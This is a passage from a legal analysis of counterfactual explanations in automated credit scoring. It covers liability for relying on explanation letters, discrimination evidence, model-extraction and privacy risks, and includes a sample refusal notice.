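Product liability won't fill that gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused loan. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence. The lender should therefore use its contract to require the vendor to keep old model versions available for reruns and to reimburse it for damages caused by false output.

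Credit agencies have argued in their defence that they supply the score but their clients make the decision. OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) accepted that an agency can't see how its clients decide, so the refused person had to prove that the score mattered. Two months earlier, LG Bayreuth had been less receptive to this defence, noting that the agency had contracts with its client banks and could have asked them. The Federal Court's presumption of October 2026 has since moved German law much closer to the Bayreuth view.

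An Austrian agency argued that a person has a right to information only if there is a specific decision, and that it was not enough for the agency to have "somehow, somewhere, at some time" favoured one. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, considered it enough that the agency's score plays a decisive role in a third party's decision.

### When Ana relies on the letter

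The faults discussed so far are the ordinary ones of giving no answer, a vague answer or a false one. A counterfactual creates a further risk because it gives the applicant something to act on. In the earlier case, Ana pays down her card to 18%, as the letter suggested, but the lender raises its threshold and refuses her again. Suppose she took the €1,260 out of a savings plan.

Courts have not tested whether the lender owes her anything. The rules below are settled, but courts made them for other kinds of statement. The first two come from English common law, which other countries follow only in part.

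Ana's simplest argument is that the lender broke a promise. A promise binds as a contract if it is definite, the other person accepts it and gives something in return, and both sides intend it to be binding. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. The court made the company pay a woman who did so, because she had accepted the offer by using the product. "Reduce your credit use to 18% and we will approve you" looks rather like that advertisement, but "With credit use of 18% we would have approved you" describes a decision the lender has already made. Even without a contract, Ana might succeed in the United States if the lender made a promise, she reasonably relied on it, and injustice would otherwise result.

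Ana could instead argue that the lender misinformed her. A claim for misrepresentation normally requires that the false statement led the claimant into a contract, and Ana has no contract because the lender refused her. She would therefore have to claim negligent misstatement and show that the lender took responsibility for the accuracy of what it told her, that the statement was false and careless, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she lost money as a result.

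*Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the case that established this kind of liability, was itself about creditworthiness. A bank carelessly told an advertising agency that one of the bank's customers was financially sound, and the agency lost about £17,000 when the customer failed. The judges held that a bank can be liable for such a statement, but the agency lost its case because this bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

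Ana's claim would fail on the element of falsity, because the letter was true when the lender sent it. The claim would be stronger if the counterfactual had been wrong from the start and the lender had never rerun it. It might also succeed if the lender had already decided to raise the threshold the following week, since a literally true statement can mislead by what it leaves out.

Showing a loss is a problem for her too. She has €1,260 less in savings, but she owes €1,260 less on her card and pays less interest. Her loss is whatever it cost her to move the money, such as a penalty for closing the savings plan early. Someone who moved to another city or paid for a training course to reach the target income would have a larger claim.

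EU consumer law is more promising for her. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even if the information is correct. The practice must also be likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. The trader need not have intended to deceive, and consumers harmed by such practices must have access to compensation.

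A single mistake in one letter to one person can be a misleading practice. The CJEU held this in 2015, in a case where a Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for his contract, so that he paid for two providers at once for a few days. Deciding to apply for another loan is probably a decision about a transaction, but it is less clear whether deciding to pay down another bank's card is one.

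The table shows how the three claims would probably turn out.

| Claim | True letter, threshold raised later | Letter false when sent | Letter says "we will approve you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Fails | Fails | May succeed |
| Negligent misstatement | Fails, unless the lender knew of the change | May succeed, if she can show loss | Fails, unless the lender never meant it |
| Misleading commercial practice | Possible, if the letter gave no hint that the rules could change | Likely to succeed | Likely to succeed if the lender refuses her |

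Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an organisation, such as a lender, could agree by contract to give people the result they want if they meet the terms of a counterfactual within a set period, although no law requires it to do so.

Honoring the conditions in its letters may not cost a lender much. If it sends 900 letters, 90 recipients might meet their conditions within six months but score below a new threshold. If 12% of such borrowers default, compared with 10% of people who just pass the new threshold, lending to them instead would lead to about two extra defaults. The lender would need exceptions for false information and for a serious change in the applicant's finances. In the EU, it could promise to apply the old model and threshold but not to approve the loan, because the Consumer Credit Directive forbids lending unless repayment is likely.

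### Counterfactuals as evidence of discrimination

In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided a case that depended on a counterfactual about protected traits. A company had refused a man credit for online purchases, and he would have got it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The company scored applicants by factors including sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence, and hadn't looked into his own income or payment history. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the prohibition with a conditional fine of €100,000.

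EU equality law makes such statements powerful evidence. The claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the company must then prove that there was none. A lender that wrote "if you had been a man, you would have had 350 points" would find its letter hard to explain away. This gives lenders a reason to leave protected traits out of their counterfactual searches, but it is a better reason to leave them out of the model.

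Scoring people on their years at an address is harder to challenge. The rule is neutral on its face, but anyone who has recently arrived in the country scores badly on it. In Ana's formula, a newcomer gets 50 points fewer than someone who has lived at the same address for ten years, and needs €1,250 more monthly income to make up for it. A counterfactual expresses this disadvantage as an amount of income, which a judge can understand.

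It doesn't prove discrimination, though. The EU's Race Equality Directive protects people from disadvantage because of their racial or ethnic origin, not because of recent migration. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish finance company asked a car buyer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU. The CJEU found no ethnic discrimination, since a person's country of birth doesn't establish their ethnic origin. A borrower would need figures showing that the address rule disadvantages a particular ethnic group, and the lender could still defend the rule as necessary to predict repayment.

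A lender may face more legal risk over the district where someone lives than over how long she has lived there. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six metres up in a district where most residents were Roma, and the CJEU accepted that this could be ethnic discrimination.

LG Bayreuth saw nothing unlawful in an agency counting how many addresses a person has had. The agency had argued that people who move often are harder for creditors to reach and miss more payments, and the claimant didn't dispute it. Nobody raised the point about migration. Germany's new ban on address data, in section 37a, may offer claimants an easier route. Bitkom (2026), a technology industry association, criticised the draft for having no exceptions. If the ban covers how long someone has lived at an address, a counterfactual that mentions this is evidence of a breach, and the claimant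 needn't prove discrimination.

### Copying the model and exposing other people's data

Lenders also worry that explanations let competitors copy their models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues used 1,150 queries to rebuild a decision tree that was trained on German credit data and hosted by a commercial service. This took under eleven minutes, and the copy was equivalent to the original. They used only the service's ordinary predictions and confidence values, without any counterfactuals.

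Counterfactuals make a model easier to copy because they show where the threshold lies. Suppose the income at which Ana passes is somewhere between €2,200 and €10,000. Someone who is told only "approved" or "refused" would need up to eight attempts to find it to within €50, halving the range each time, while a counterfactual gives it in one attempt. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) showed in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* that copies trained on counterfactuals can match the original closely even with few queries.

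How well a limit on queries works depends on the model. A limit does almost nothing for Ana's lender, because its formula has only five unknown numbers, and one customer could work them all out from her score and four queries that each change a single input. Working out the decision tree would have taken 230 applicants making five queries each. A competitor could invent the applicants, but submitting 230 false credit applications is a crime and easy to spot.

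A blanket claim of trade secrecy is no defence in the EU, but courts have mostly not tested whether the risk of copying justifies withholding a particular counterfactual. LG Bayreuth saw no sign that third parties could rebuild the agency's system if people were told what their score would be without each item. That seems too optimistic for an additive score, because the difference between the scores with and without an item is exactly the number of points for that item, and a few hundred people could pool their letters to reconstruct the system. The court observed more persuasively that an agency's position depends less on its program than on the many companies that keep reporting data to it, which a competitor can't copy from a letter.

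Leaks of other people's data are more worrying, because the victims have no say in them. Some methods use the most similar approved person in the lender's records as the counterfactual. *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2023) describes the danger. Suppose the lender tells Ana that she would have passed with 11 years at her address, credit use of 31%, no missed payment and an income of €2,740. If those are a real customer's details, and Ana knows that her neighbour moved in 11 years ago and borrows from the same lender, she may have learned his salary. The paper suggests giving only counterfactuals that fit at least a set number of people. Rounding the income to €2,700 is a cruder precaution, and the lender would have to check that an applicant with the rounded income would still pass.

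Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* that even a calculated counterfactual can reveal personal information, because its distance from the person it was calculated for can indicate whether the model was trained on her data. For a lender's model, this may disclose only that she was once a customer, but for a model trained on patients with one disease, it would disclose her diagnosis. Disclosing someone's salary or illness in another person's letter would clearly breach the GDPR, and the victim could claim damages. Whether a court would treat a statistical guess about training data the same way is untested.

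### Gaming the score

Applicants can raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers, but there is little law on this. Liability depends largely on whether the applicant lies. A man who learns that an income of €3,250 would qualify him for a loan and forges a payslip for that amount commits fraud against the lender. The lender can look for such fraud by checking whether unusually many new applicants report incomes just over €3,250, and by asking their employers to confirm them.

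Ana deceives nobody if she lowers her credit utilisation by getting a higher card limit. The lender may lose money on such loans, but only because it chose an input that people can change without repaying anything. LG Bayreuth considered it a point in favour of its order that people would learn how to avoid behaviour that lowers their scores, and lenders can hardly object if borrowers pay on time to protect their scores.

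The argument is stronger for fraud detection. The explanation "If you had logged in from one device, we would not have suspended your account" helps an honest driver, but a dishonest one could use it to avoid detection by logging in from only one phone. A platform could reasonably keep the detection rule secret and still give the driver the times and places of the suspicious logins.

### Silence and vagueness

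Courts have already awarded money to people who were told too little, so a cautious legal department that may prefer to say as little as possible would still risk liability. The woman in Bayreuth got €3,000 because the agency's answer left her guessing, and the lender in *Fischl* lost over four vague words. No comparable award is known for a true counterfactual that an applicant relied on.

Refusing to give an explanation can also help to prove discrimination. Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia, applied twice for a job in Germany that matched her qualifications, and the employer rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. In 2012 the CJEU held that EU equality law gave her no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989,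 women could not tell how their employer set their pay. Once they had shown that women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that its system was fair. A lender that uses an unexplained score could face the same burden of proof.

A sufficient explanation, however, can end a dispute. An Amsterdam court penalised Uber in October 2023 for failing to explain two drivers' dismissals but found that the company had adequately explained a third, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

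### A sample notice

Ana's lender could send her the following letter if the software decided alone and the lender has rerun every figure on the live system.

> **Decision on your loan application, 5 December 2026**
>
> Our software refused your application. No employee reviewed it. You had 308 points and needed 350.
>
> We started from 300 points and added or subtracted points for four pieces of information:
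>
> - Monthly net income: €2,200, from your payslip (plus 88)
> - Time at your address: 2 years, from your application (plus 10)
> - Missed payments in the last 24 months: one, from your credit agency report (minus 30)
> - Credit limit used: 60%, which is €1,800 of €3,000, from the same report (minus 60)
>
> Please check these. If anything is wrong, tell us and we will correct our records and look at your application again. We enclose the credit agency's address so you can have its records corrected too.
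>
> You would have had 350 points with any one of these changes:
>
> - a monthly income of €3,250
> - credit use of 18%
> - no missed payment and a monthly income of €2,500
> - 10 years and 5 months at your address
>
> Each line assumes that everything else stays as listed above. Moving house, another missed payment or higher credit use would lower your score. If you want to reduce your credit use, we recommend repaying debt, because we may stop counting a higher card limit in your favour.
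>
> We calculated these figures with version 4.2 of our scoring model and the threshold in use on 5 December 2026. We may change either at any time, so we do not promise to approve a later application that meets one of these conditions. Please contact us before you spend money to meet one.
>
> You can ask for an employee to review this decision, give us your view and challenge the result. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

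A lender willing to honour its letters could replace the sentence about changes with this: "If you apply again by 5 June 2027, we will use the same model and threshold. We will still check your information, and we cannot lend if you are unlikely to be able to repay." The lender should expect a court to enforce that promise. In the United States, the letter would also have to state the principal reasons and include the standard ECOA notice about discrimination.

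The warning about later changes should defeat a claim that the lender promised Ana a loan, and it makes it less reasonable to rely on the letter without calling first. It does not excuse a figure that was wrong on 5 December. In *Hedley Byrne* a disclaimer was enough to protect the bank, but that dispute was between businesses, and British law now requires disclaimers aimed at consumers to be fair. Under EU consumer law a warning counts only as part of the overall impression, so it won't help a lender whose covering email says "You're only €1,050 away from your loan!"

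The lender also cannot use the letter to reduce Ana's rights under the GDPR or equality law. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, she can have the error corrected and claim for any damage it caused, whatever the letter says about later applications. If version 4.2 treats women worse than men, the record of its version number mainly makes that easier to prove.
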